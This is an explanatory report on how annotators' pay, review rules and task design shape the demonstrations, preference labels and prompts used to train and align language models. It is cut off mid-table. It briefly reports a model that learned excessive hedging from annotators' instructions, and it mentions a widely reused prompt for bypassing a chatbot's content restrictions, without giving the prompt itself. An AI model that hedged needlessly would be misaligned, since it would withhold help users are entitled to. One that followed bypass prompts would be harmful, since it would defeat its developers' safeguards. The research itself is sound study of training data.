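# How Pay and Task Design Shape the Human Data Used to Align AI

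## How people are paid to write and judge text for AI training

A language model is a program that predicts text. It gets most of its ability from pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next word across trillions of words taken largely from the web. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, since questions on the web often come in lists. To turn it into a chatbot that answers, developers pay people to write example answers and to judge the answers that models produce.

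In this report, "annotator" means anyone paid to write, rate or correct text so that a developer can train or test a model on it. The industry also calls these people labelers, raters, contractors or AI trainers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labeling (for example, naming what is in a picture), evaluation (scoring something or picking the better of two) and production (making something new). Chatbots depend mainly on evaluation and production.

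Developers treat what annotators write and choose as evidence of how people communicate and what they value. Annotators work under instructions for a company that can reject what they submit, so the data also reflects the demands of the job. The extent of this influence matters if a model is going to copy the data.

### One prompt, from annotator to model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for this kind of training. The paper presents OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One prompt in it is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career," which OpenAI's researchers made up to resemble what customers were typing.

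First, an annotator reads the prompt, works out what the person probably wants, and types a reply with five ideas in it. This reply is called a demonstration because it is written as an example for the model to imitate. The developer then trains the model further to predict such replies word by word, which is called supervised fine-tuning. If the reply begins "Try mentoring", training raises the probability that the model assigns to "Try" after the prompt, then to "mentoring" after "Try", and so on. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log q(word | prompt, earlier words), where q is the model's probability. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the annotator believed the advice or wrote it in a hurry.

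Next, the fine-tuned model produces several replies to the career prompt, and an annotator compares them. This produces a preference label, a record of which reply the annotator judged better or of the score given. OpenAI's annotators scored each reply from 1 to 7, then ranked four to nine replies at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because K replies contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four replies give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

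From those pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r(x, y). For a pair in which the annotator preferred reply a to reply b, training lowers

−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the annotator would prefer a. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of one point gives about 73%, and a difference of two gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI shifted the scale so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero.

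The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty that grows as the model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point is meant to keep it from producing odd text that happens to score well. No annotator reads these answers during training. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 rounds of this process on about 31,000 prompts.

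### The people behind InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and the researchers checked how often the answers matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these replies out of 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The final choice was partly subjective, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 on writing. OpenAI therefore selected people who tended to agree with its researchers.

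In an anonymous survey that 19 of them answered, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree.

Their instructions defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" in detail, and the researchers settled edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rank the same two replies in opposite orders in the two phases without changing their opinion of either. For borderline cases in the evaluations, annotators had to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a "customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task", which is a more specific question than which reply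 they liked.

Annotators also wrote most of the prompts for the demonstrations. Of the 12,725 training prompts in that set, 11,295 came from contractors and 1,430 from customers. Some contractors' prompts were arbitrary tasks, some were an instruction with several worked examples, and some followed uses that people on OpenAI's waiting list had described. The typical demonstration of "desired behaviour" was only about a sentence long. The median was 18 tokens on contractors' prompts and 39 on customers' prompts (a token is a word or a piece of one). This is partly an effect of the interface, which had annotators write an instruction and several examples, from which OpenAI assembled multiple training items. The ranking data looked more like real use, because customers supplied four fifths of its 33,207 prompts.

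The training worked very well by OpenAI's main measure, which was annotators' preferences. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the pretrained model it was built on, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. In their judgment, a modest amount of paid human work had changed the model's behaviour more than a hundredfold increase in size.

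The judges, though, were mostly the people who had supplied the training data, so Ouyang and colleagues brought in a second group who had produced none of it and had not gone through the screening. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reward models trained on some annotators' choices also predicted other annotators' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. These results are decent evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of forty individuals. They are much weaker evidence about whether the job itself shaped the annotators' judgments, because the second group came from the same vendors and was also paid to judge outputs.

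Agreement between annotators has the same limit. OpenAI's training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the unscreened group 77%. Harvey and colleagues argue that figures like these measure reliability, meaning whether another annotator would give the same answer, but not validity, meaning whether the answer captures what it is meant to. Annotators can agree because they all read an ambiguous instruction the same way.

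OpenAI's researchers wrote that the preferences of InstructGPT's annotators depended on the instructions, on who gave them, and on "the context in which they received them (as a paid job)". They also suspected that one instruction had made the model more likely to hedge. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed several possibilities. Annotators had been told to reward humility about what one knows, and the researchers thought the reward model had learned to favor hedging as a result. They did not test that explanation.

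### What developers still pay people for in 2026

Models now write much of the text that other models train on. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion tokens of text in the training corpus. The sources include web pages, licensed data, chats from users who allow it, "prompts and preference data", and synthetic text, some of it from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published later that year, describes the work of its crowd workers as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Neither document gives the share of training text that people were paid to write.

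*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and found a similar shift in research, from people generating labels to people checking what a machine has generated. People who start from a plausible machine suggestion are more likely to confirm it than to do the work of disagreeing.

People still write from scratch, but the writing has become more specialised. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report by The Verge and New York Magazine republished by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former journalist and marketer under the pseudonym Katya. Katya took a job through Mercor, a company that sells training data, and joined several hundred people who were inventing prompts that a chatbot user might type. For each prompt, they wrote an ideal response and then a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and nobody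 told Katya whose model it was or what the data was for. Katya's next project was to rate real conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam, on points such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions.

The checklist, or rubric, is the newer product. According to 凤凰网's version of the report, AI companies want rubrics because training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs and a model can learn from that check by trial and error. No such check exists for financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what good work looks like. A grader, often another model, can then mark any number of attempts against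 the rubric, so an afternoon an annotator spends writing criteria may shape far more training than one demonstration would.

According to Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code*, about 1,000 software engineers working through the contractor Snorkel AI give feedback on the answers of Anthropic's coding tool so that it can mimic a professional developer. Feedback can also be a written critique or a corrected draft, both of which Ouyang and colleagues proposed as possible improvements on plain comparisons.

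Some human data is used only to test models. For example, Mercor builds the professional tasks in its *APEX Benchmarks* with experts it hires. One benchmark gives AI agents tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take several hours. Annotators' ideas of good work determine which model ranks highest on these tests.

### Who does the work

Much of the older research on annotators concerns open crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where almost anyone can sign up and do small tasks for small sums. Those platforms still exist, but there are now more managed ones too. Outlier, for example, which Scale AI launched in 2023, uses remote workers to improve models. Nieman Lab found journalists there who were supplementing their income or had left journalism, and lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among Scale AI's customers.

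Further up the pay scale, Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also describes people who do this work alongside full-time jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find other work.

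These workers are contractors who move between projects and platforms. According to an account that Longreads excerpted, one screenwriter worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Such a worker might write under several sets of rules within a few months and contribute to several datasets.

### Two contexts, c and c*

Let x be a prompt, y a response, and c the elicitation context, meaning everything about the setting in which someone produced the response, including instructions, format, audience, pay, checks and time limits. A dataset is then a sample from p(y | x, c), the probability of each response to x in context c. For preference labels, x also includes the responses being compared, and y is the annotator's judgment.

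Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model's distribution, q(y | x), toward the one that generated the data, p(y | x, c). For a given prompt, the average training loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(y | x, c) to q(y | x), which measures how much the two differ and is zero only when they are identical. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore reproduces p(y | x, c) or, if the dataset pools several projects, a weighted average of the distributions for their contexts. Collecting more demonstrations under the same conditions gives a more precise estimate of p(y | x, c), but there is no reason to expect a better estimate of anything else.

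Whether that is a problem depends on the alignment target, the behaviour or standard that training is meant to make a model match. An imitation-based target is what humans would say or do, learned from examples. Such a target usually refers to behaviour in another context, c*. For the career prompt, c* might be a thoughtful friend talking to someone they know, while c is a contractor typing into a form for a stranger who may not exist. For the coding project, c* is presumably a developer working on a real product, while c is a contractor doing paid tasks for a feedback programme.

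The question is how far p(y | x, c) and p(y | x, c*) differ, and in what respects. A single overall distance would not say much. It is more informative to pick a feature f(y), such as the length of a reply, the number of hedges, or whether the writer admits to not knowing, and compare its average in the two contexts:

E[f(y) | x, c] − E[f(y) | x, c*].

The gap between how people write as annotators and how they write or speak elsewhere may be near zero for one feature and large for another. A doctor working as an annotator might reach the same diagnosis as in the clinic but explain it very differently from how doctors talk to patients. Not every gap is a fault. OpenAI wanted responses that did what the user intended, not ones that matched ordinary conversation. If a user asked for career advice, it would not have wanted the reply of a friend who was tired of the subject.

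The comparison is hard because developers have plenty of samples from c and few from c*. Some are trying to get more from c*. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots because its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers (Token Runner, *Teaching AI to Do Your Job*, 2026). Accounts conflict on whether Meta trained a model on any of the recordings. The recordings would be closer to c* than a task written for the purpose, but not identical to it, because the employees knew about the recording and could not opt out on a work laptop.

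## How writing for a task differs from ordinary communication

Meta's employees knew about the recording, but they were doing work they would have done anyway. An annotator's task exists only because somebody wants the data. Researchers describe this difference with two terms, naturalness and ecological validity, which overlap but have different meanings.

Naturalness is how closely the behaviour in a dataset matches what people do when nobody is collecting data from them. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) want to make naturalness the basis of data quality. They describe it as how people behave "in routine activities, online or offline, in an authentic manner", and their examples include editing Wikipedia, joining Reddit discussions and posting photos on Flickr.

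Ecological validity is a term from psychology for how well a study's findings hold in naturally occurring situations. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, applied it to datasets for software that people talk to, such as voice assistants. In their ideal procedure, researchers find people who need help with a task, record them getting that help, train a model on the recordings, and then ask the same kind of people whether the model satisfies them. Since the assistant doesn't exist yet during recording, a hidden person plays its part, a method called Wizard of Oz.

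A dataset can be natural without being ecologically valid, and vice versa. Two friends choosing a restaurant talk naturally, but a recording of them would be a poor guide to how either would ask a phone to book a table, because people adjust their language to the listener. A Wizard of Oz session is nobody's routine activity, but it may be good evidence of how people would address the machine. Ecological validity depends on the intended use, c*, so the same text can be valid for one use and misleading for another.

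Naturalness is separate from sincerity, which is whether writers mean what they write, and from competence, which is whether the writing is any good. Forums are full of natural answers that are wrong. Polish doesn't indicate whether writing is natural, either. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, a 2026 study of how prompts affect the political stances of language models, annotators ranked prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. The guidelines ruled out counting a formal tone or careful structure against a prompt, because many real users ask chatbots for help with essays and reports.

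### Votes, wages and feelings

Santy and colleagues count Reddit as a natural source, while acknowledging that such sites use badges and reputation systems. That seems right, because even a post written to win votes would exist whether or not anyone trained a model on it. Such a post may still be insincere, and though it is good evidence of how people perform for strangers, it is poor evidence of how they advise a friend.

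Santy and colleagues want interactions "free from artificial constraints or incentives", a standard that is harder to apply to a support agent answering a real customer. The agent earns a wage and may have to follow a script, but the customer has a real problem, and the call would take place even if no one were building a dataset. If wages made speech unnatural, most of what doctors and teachers say at work would be unnatural too. The agent may say "I'm sorry to hear that" without meaning it, but customers do hear this in real support calls.

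Suppose an annotator who has recently lost a job gets the career prompt from InstructGPT's training data and writes a sincere reply. It could be more helpful than a friend's. But the annotator is still writing to someone who may not exist, and the annotator cannot ask what the career is or what went wrong. The reply may resemble ordinary advice in its warmth and honesty but differ in other respects, such as whether it includes a question.

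People nearly always write with some incentive, even if it is only the wish to look clever or to end a conversation politely. Removing pay would therefore produce text from a different context, not a pure sample of human communication, and researchers would still need to ask whether that context resembles c*.

### What the task leaves out

People usually ask questions because they want answers, but annotators often have to invent questions without wanting the answers. The effect is clear in datasets of questions about pictures. VQA, a dataset of more than 750,000 such questions, was built partly with blind users in mind, but its questions came from sighted crowdworkers who were told to "stump this smart robot". A later project, VizWiz, gathered questions that blind people asked about photos they had taken themselves. As de Vries and colleagues recount, these questions were conversational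 and sometimes incomplete, and 21% required reading text in the picture. Many had no answer because the photo was blurred or showed the wrong thing. Models built for VQA-style questions performed poorly on them.

Pay alone probably doesn't explain that gap. The crowdworkers could see, were given a different instruction and had no use for the answers, and any of these differences would change what they asked. The crowdworkers who wrote questions for SQuAD, a well-known dataset, didn't need answers either. They were asking about Wikipedia articles they had in front of them. For another dataset, Spider, 11 computer science students wrote 20 to 50 questions for each of 200 databases. One question asks for the names of customers who bought the product "food" at least once, which sounds like a database query translated into English.

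An annotator usually has no history with the reader. People who share a history leave out what has already been said. De Vries and colleagues cite a simulated sales conversation from 1983 in which a customer asks for the largest disk under $40,000, hears the answer, and then says only "The largest under $50 000?" In a later study of people querying a database, 36% of questions depended on earlier ones in this way, but a dataset of single questions and complete answers contains no such questions.

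Finally, people in ordinary life can decline to answer, and they mostly do. Someone reading a forum passes over hundreds of questions and replies to one. An annotator who leaves the box empty has nothing to submit. Suppose that person i would reply to prompt x in ordinary life with probability πᵢ, and would then write y with probability pᵢ(y | x). The replies that actually appear follow

p(y | x, c*) = Σ πᵢ pᵢ(y | x) / Σ πᵢ,

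so people who are keen to answer count for more. A paid task gives more equal weight to everyone who receives the prompt. The two averages can differ even if nobody changes a word of what they would have written. The difference can favour either side, since the people most eager to answer a medical question on a forum aren't always the ones who know the answer.

### Paid workers and volunteers on the same task

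Molteni, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Service registration chatbot*, gave paid and unpaid people the same writing task. Software generated stilted dialogues about signing up for SiirtoSoitto, a free service that warns car owners in Helsinki about roadworks and towing, and people rewrote them in normal language. The paid writers were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $0.50 a task, and the unpaid writers were users of SiirtoSoitto's chatbot who volunteered. Given the line "provide reference for: Phone number", one worker wrote "please provide phone number" and one volunteer wrote "can you still give me your phone number please?"

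The workers' rewrites used less varied language than the volunteers'. The ratio of different words to total words was 0.104 for the workers and 0.161 for the volunteers. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, and the workers produced 7,723 tokens to the volunteers' 5,069. But length can't explain the whole gap. The ratios imply that each group used roughly 800 different words, so the workers wrote half as much again without using a larger vocabulary. A second measure compared two rewrites of the same line and favoured the one with rarer phrases. The volunteers' rewrites scored higher 270 times and the workers' 155 times. The researchers also rejected about 25% of the workers' submissions for not following the instructions, compared with 10% of the volunteers'.

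Twenty evaluators scored the dialogues out of 5, and Molteni and colleagues found no significant differences between the ratings for volunteers and workers. The volunteers scored 4.15 for naturalness and the workers 4.05, while the workers scored higher on clearness, by 4.30 to 4.05. A plainer vocabulary may be good enough for a task like asking for someone's phone number.

Pay could explain the difference in vocabulary, but so could other differences between the two groups. The volunteers already knew the service and had decided to help it, while the workers had probably never heard of it. Format may also have played a small part, because the volunteers rewrote lines one at a time in a messaging app and the workers used a web page. Paying a random half of SiirtoSoitto's users would have isolated the effect of pay. Even then, both groups would have been writing for a task, since nobody in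 either group needed the phone number.

### The same kind of worker with a different brief

MultiWOZ is a large public dataset of conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and trains. Crowdworkers played the customers, following briefs that software generated from templates. De Vries and colleagues noticed that many workers repeated the brief. One wrote "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", where most people would probably say "Chinese restaurant".

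*Crowdsourcing Ecologically-Valid Dialogue Data for German* (2021) describes an attempt to collect more realistic dialogue from the same kind of workers. The researchers wrote ten scenarios by hand without stating what the customer wanted. In one, the worker has come to love baguettes and cheese after several holidays in Brittany with a girlfriend, and wants to take her and their dachshund out to dinner. The worker has to infer that they need a French restaurant that allows dogs. The researchers then compared the resulting 113 dialogues with 113 restaurant dialogues of similar length from MultiWOZ.

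In the MultiWOZ sample, customers repeated 51% of the meaningful words in their briefs, compared with 15% in the German dialogues. Customers raised their requirements in exactly the order of the brief in 46 of the MultiWOZ dialogues but only five of the German ones. When a first choice was unavailable and the customer asked for something else, the MultiWOZ brief had supplied the alternative in all 43 cases, whereas workers in the German dialogues came up with their own in 27 of 31.

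Since paid crowdworkers wrote both sets, the format of the task is the most likely cause of the difference. Language may also play a part, though the researchers reduced words to their dictionary forms so that German case endings would not hide matches. Some of the drop in copied words follows from the design, because a worker can't copy "French" from a scenario that doesn't contain it. The alternatives are better evidence, because there the workers were making decisions and not just finding other words. The German dialogues draw less on the brief, but the study had no real bookings to compare them with, and nobody measured how closely they resemble the way real customers talk.

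### In the laboratory and online

Collecting dialogues in a laboratory is slow and expensive, but researchers tend to regard the results as high quality. Crowdsourcing is faster and cheaper. In *The Lab vs The Crowd*, Lopes, Chiyah Garcia and Hastie (2020) compared the data from the two methods. Participants had to send robots to deal with an emergency on an offshore energy platform before a deadline. In the laboratory, people recruited on a university campus spoke to a social robot or smart speaker that a researcher secretly controlled. Online, pairs of Mechanical Turk workers typed to each other, with one playing the assistant.

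The laboratory dialogues averaged 49 turns and the online ones 25. Models trained on the online dialogues gave fewer updates on things like the robots' batteries, and produced phrases like "Hold on 2 seconds" less often. The researchers suggest that this reflects crowdworkers' tendency to streamline tasks, which is plausible when a ten-minute job pays a flat fee of about $1.50.

But about four fifths of the missing turns were the assistant's, and the laboratory assistant was a researcher who had mastered the task. Speech also needs more filler than typing, because silence is awkward when someone is waiting. The human operators' turns were nearly the same length in both settings, at 4.4 and 4.6 words. The study can't separate the effects of pay, format and people, and the researchers proposed repeating it online with a single trained assistant.

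They also found that a model learned faster from the laboratory data. With equal numbers of dialogues, it predicted the assistant's next move correctly 66.2% of the time after training on laboratory data and 58.1% after training on online data. It needed more than twice as many online dialogues to reach 65.0%. This result is useful for anyone building an emergency assistant, but it is weak evidence of how natural the dialogues were, because one expert is easier to predict than dozens of strangers.

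In an earlier comparison, Saunders, Bex and Woods (2013), in *Crowdsourcing a Normative Natural Language Dataset*, asked 99 online workers and 60 laboratory participants to describe half-minute film clips. The workers were paid $0.25 per description and the laboratory participants $10 an hour. The workers' descriptions were longer, averaging 33 words against 28, but used a less varied vocabulary. The difference in length is the opposite of what we would expect if payment per description always made people write less. However, the laboratory participants were also decades older and better educated, and they spoke their descriptions instead of typing them, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the pay scheme.

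The two groups reported much the same content, though their descriptions differed in length and vocabulary. A description from one group shared more words with the other group's descriptions of the same clip than with those of other clips.

### Acted calls and real ones

*NATCS* (Gung, Moeng and colleagues, 2023), from Amazon, offers the comparison closest to ordinary communication. The researchers had transcripts of real phone calls to five call centres in retail and finance, and they paid fluent speakers of American English by the hour to act out similar calls. To make the acted calls lifelike, the researchers read ten real ones, listed what made them messy, and set quotas for these features. For example, 60% of the acted calls had to include small talk, 10% a change of mind about the purpose of the call, and 5% frustration.

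The table compares these acted calls with the real ones and with two older datasets. In MultiDoGO, crowdworkers chatted with trained agents. For SGD, a simulator produced conversation outlines and crowdworkers put them into words. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for a language model to predict, so a higher figure means less predictable conversation. Six researchers gave the ratings after reading short extracts.

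| | MultiDoGO | SGD | Acted calls | Real calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns per conversation | 16 | 20 | 60–72 | 53–100 |
| Perplexity | 4.9 | 7.0 | 11.7 | 15.5 |
| Realism (out of 5) | 2.85 | 3.36 | 4.34 | 4.71 |
| Customer's concision (out of 5) | 4.21 | 4.66 | 3.58 | 2.87 |
| Turns that advance the task | 55% | 61% | 45% | 28% |
| Vocabulary diversity | 46.6 | 38.3 | 35–37 | 31–38 |

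Customers in real calls rambled more than people in the older datasets, and they scored poorly for concision. In nearly three quarters of the turns in these calls, the researchers recognised nothing that moved the task forward.

The last row is evidence against treating a rich vocabulary as a sign of natural language. People repeat themselves on the phone, and on a measure designed to be less sensitive to length, the real calls were no more diverse than the scripted datasets, and mostly less so. The volunteers' richer rewrites in Helsinki were therefore not necessarily more natural than the workers' plain ones. Predictability is not a reliable general measure either, because Gung and colleagues take low predictability as a sign of realism, while Lopes and colleagues valued the consistency of their laboratory data. A feature can show that data is natural only if someone has first measured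 that feature in c*.

Much of the difference between the older datasets and the real calls comes from format and purpose, since the older datasets imitate written exchanges with a bot rather than phone calls between people. The acted calls differ less from the real ones, and this difference is harder to attribute to pay because call-centre agents are paid too. The actors had instructions and no problem of their own, and some of the businesses they pretended to represent were in different industries.

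The researchers also tested whether realism matters for training. They trained a classifier to identify the purpose of each turn in a conversation, then tested it on real calls. It scored 31.6 out of 100 after training on SGD, 54.1 after training on the acted calls, and 59.6 after training on real calls from other businesses. Careful acting closed most of the gap between SGD and real calls because someone had first looked at what real callers do.

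### Invented prompts and logged ones

Chatbot developers can make a similar comparison with prompts, since logs show what users type when they want something. For the best-known public log, *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to OpenAI's models from April 2023 and published about a million of the resulting conversations. They compared these with Open Assistant, for which volunteers made up prompts; Dolly, whose prompts they describe as expert-written; and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a log from a website where people try out and compare chatbots.

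The prompts in WildChat are messier than those annotators usually write. One reads, in full, "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". Another user asks whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then asks in the next message for code for a web page that splits a bill. Some users switch languages mid-sentence. User messages in WildChat average 296 tokens, compared with 33 in Open Assistant and 110 in Dolly, although a few very long messages raise WildChat's average. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as toxic, compared with 0.53% in Open Assistant and none in Dolly.

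Real prompts vary so much in length and toxicity that neither reliably distinguishes them from invented ones. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is also a log, the average message is 70 tokens, shorter than in Dolly. Another set of volunteers' prompts, from a site for comparing chatbots that can search the web, averages about a tenth of the length of WildChat's. *Search Arena* (2025) attributes this to people often wanting a quick fact. People also leave out a good deal when they decide which conversations to publish, and ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, has a toxicity rate of only 0.16%.

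Pay can't explain why Open Assistant differs from WildChat, because its contributors were unpaid. But they knew they were building a dataset, and had little reason to paste in a long document they needed summarised. The choice of people also matters. The causes are even harder to separate for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of crowdworkers' conversations and preference labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared its helpfulness portion with a newer preference dataset, HelpSteer3, and found that HelpSteer3's prompts and preferred responses were much longer. The two also differ in where the responses came from and how annotators labelled them, so the paper does not attribute the drop in performance between datasets to any single factor.

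Zhao and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the same model on each dataset's prompts and measured how well it predicted the prompts in the others. The model trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant's prompts better than any model except the one trained on Open Assistant itself. On a visual map of the prompts, WildChat covered nearly all the area that the other datasets covered, and some more. WildChat is far larger than most of them, which must help, but the result still suggests that people who invent prompts mostly write things that real users might type, and miss much of what else real users type.

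### The price of real conversations

The obvious remedy for invented text is to collect more text from real use. Companies with popular products have plenty of it, but they rarely share it because of customers' privacy and its commercial value. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, draws on Microsoft Bing Copilot logs that its researchers cannot release, so it repeats the analysis on the public WildChat dataset to let others check it.

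WildChat gave users free access to models that otherwise cost money. In return, users agreed on two separate screens that the researchers could collect and publish what they typed. The researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and scrambled users' internet addresses. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that users may still reveal personal information in what they write, and that the scrambled addresses could allow someone to link one user's conversations. The risk is considerable because some people use chatbots for private matters. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) sorted WildChat's prompts by purpose and needed categories for personal problems and sexual role-play. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people, such as a colleague whose email they paste in.

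Asking for consent also changes the context, in principle by making people more guarded. WildChat's anonymity seems to have had the opposite effect. The service required no account, and its creators suspect that it attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that could identify them. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to write fiction, reports that 43.5% of the story requests in WildChat are explicit. Zhao and colleagues found one prompt for bypassing a model's restrictions on sexual content 3,903 times, from only 211 users.

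The WildChat sample is skewed in other ways. The service ran on Hugging Face, a site for people who work with AI models, and links to it spread on Reddit. More than 15% of conversations came from Russia and 10% from China. LMSYS-Chat-1M is skewed differently, because many of its users came to test chatbots rather than use them. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, with hostile and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both logs, found a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, neither of which one would expect from a cross-section of the public.

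Free access to WildChat attracted scripts as well as people, so some of its traffic isn't conversation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which used WildChat to test how well models explain their own behaviour, found large groups of nearly identical automated prompts and kept at most five that shared the same first 100 characters. The number of daily conversations in the later part of WildChat fluctuates so much that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards.

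Even a perfect log would become outdated, because users learn what a chatbot responds to and change how they ask. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines this process in WildChat's transcripts. The c* that a developer wants to match therefore depends partly on the chatbots that people have already used. Prompts also vary between groups of users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) trains models on prompts from earlier months or from one group, then tests them on prompts from later months or from another group.

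Chatbot logs have a more basic limitation for an imitation-based target, which is that the replies come from a model, even though the prompts come mostly from people. A small open model that Zhao and colleagues trained on WildChat slightly outscored comparable models on a standard test of chatbots, but it had learned to imitate ChatGPT. Logs can replace the prompts that annotators invent, but they don't contain the examples of one person answering another that could replace annotators' demonstrations. Those examples have to come from places where people answer each other, such as forums and call centres. Gung and colleagues used transcripts that belong to businesses, and they publicly released only the acted calls.

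As a cheaper compromise, De Vries and colleagues recommend starting with a small amount of realistic data, used only for testing. A developer could keep training on paid writing and check the result against a modest sample from c*, collected with proper consent. The training data would be no more natural, but the test would show which of its peculiarities affect the people who use the model.

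## What annotators are paid and penalised for

Suppose two annotators get the career prompt from InstructGPT's training data. One earns a dollar for each reply the company accepts, and the other earns $15 an hour. Only the first loses money by stopping to think about what kind of career the person has, so the two could write different replies even if they hold the same opinions about careers.

### What each rule rewards

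Open crowdwork platforms mostly pay piece rates, a fixed sum for each accepted item. Every extra minute spent on an item lowers the annotator's hourly income, so piece rates reward the shortest reply that a reviewer will accept. They also reward reuse, because an annotator who has written one decent list of tips on motivation can quickly adapt it to the next prompt on the subject.

Hourly pay removes the annotator's reason to hurry, but it gives the company a reason to cap the time for each item. Under a cap, the annotator gains nothing by finishing early and may lose pay by running over. Annotators then tend to polish easy prompts more than necessary and do only as much on hard ones as the time allows.

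On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the client who posts a task can reject a worker's submission. The worker then gets no pay and a lower approval rating, which is the share of past submissions that clients have accepted. Many clients admit only workers above a certain rating. It is therefore safest for workers to write text that no reviewer could object to, following the instructions to the letter and avoiding the jokes, strong opinions and odd formats that a friend might use.

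A bonus rewards whatever the company measures. If reviewers' scores decide who gets it, annotators have a reason to write for the reviewer instead of the imagined user. Bonuses often depend on gold questions, which are test items with known answers that the company mixes into the work. These reward attention, but they also reward giving the official answer, so an annotator who recognises a test item and disagrees with that answer does better to give it anyway.

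When nobody knows the right answer, a company can compare annotators' answers and keep or pay those who agree with the majority. This rewards annotators for correctly guessing what others will choose, so those with unusual tastes do better by hiding them.

A minimum length rewards padding. If a reply must reach 150 words, an annotator with 80 words of advice will probably add an introduction, a summary and some encouragement.

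### Two cents and twenty seconds

Several of these rules applied to the E2E dataset, about 50,000 short restaurant descriptions for training software that turns data into sentences. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) explain that they showed workers on the CrowdFlower platform a few facts about a restaurant, such as its name, price range and customer rating, and had them write these up as a recommendation. The workers earned $0.02 a page.

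The researchers expected a page to take about 20 seconds, and the platform removed anyone who finished faster. At two cents a page, the expected wage was $3.60 an hour, which was also the most a worker could earn. A worker who spent 40 seconds writing a better sentence earned $1.80 an hour.

Software also checked the length of each text. The minimum, in characters, was

(length of the list of facts) − 10 × (number of facts).

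The 10 accounts for the label and brackets around each fact, so a description had to be roughly as long as the facts themselves. Other checks blocked unusual characters and stopped workers from submitting the same text several times.

One list gave the name The Wrestlers, the price range "cheap" and a rating of 1 out of 5, which set a minimum length of about 30 characters. The dataset's description reads "The Wrestlers offers competitive prices, but isn't rated highly by customers." By this formula, "The Wrestlers is cheap, rated 1 of 5" would also have passed and earned the same two cents. In the researchers' small trial, the checks caught every bad submission, but they could only measure speed, length, characters and repetition, not whether a sentence was natural or true. The worker who wrote about competitive prices did more than the rules required, so the rules can't fully explain what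 people write.

### When careful work pays

An invented example shows how strong the pull towards haste can be. A company pays $1 for each accepted response. One annotator works carefully and another hastily, with these results:

| | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
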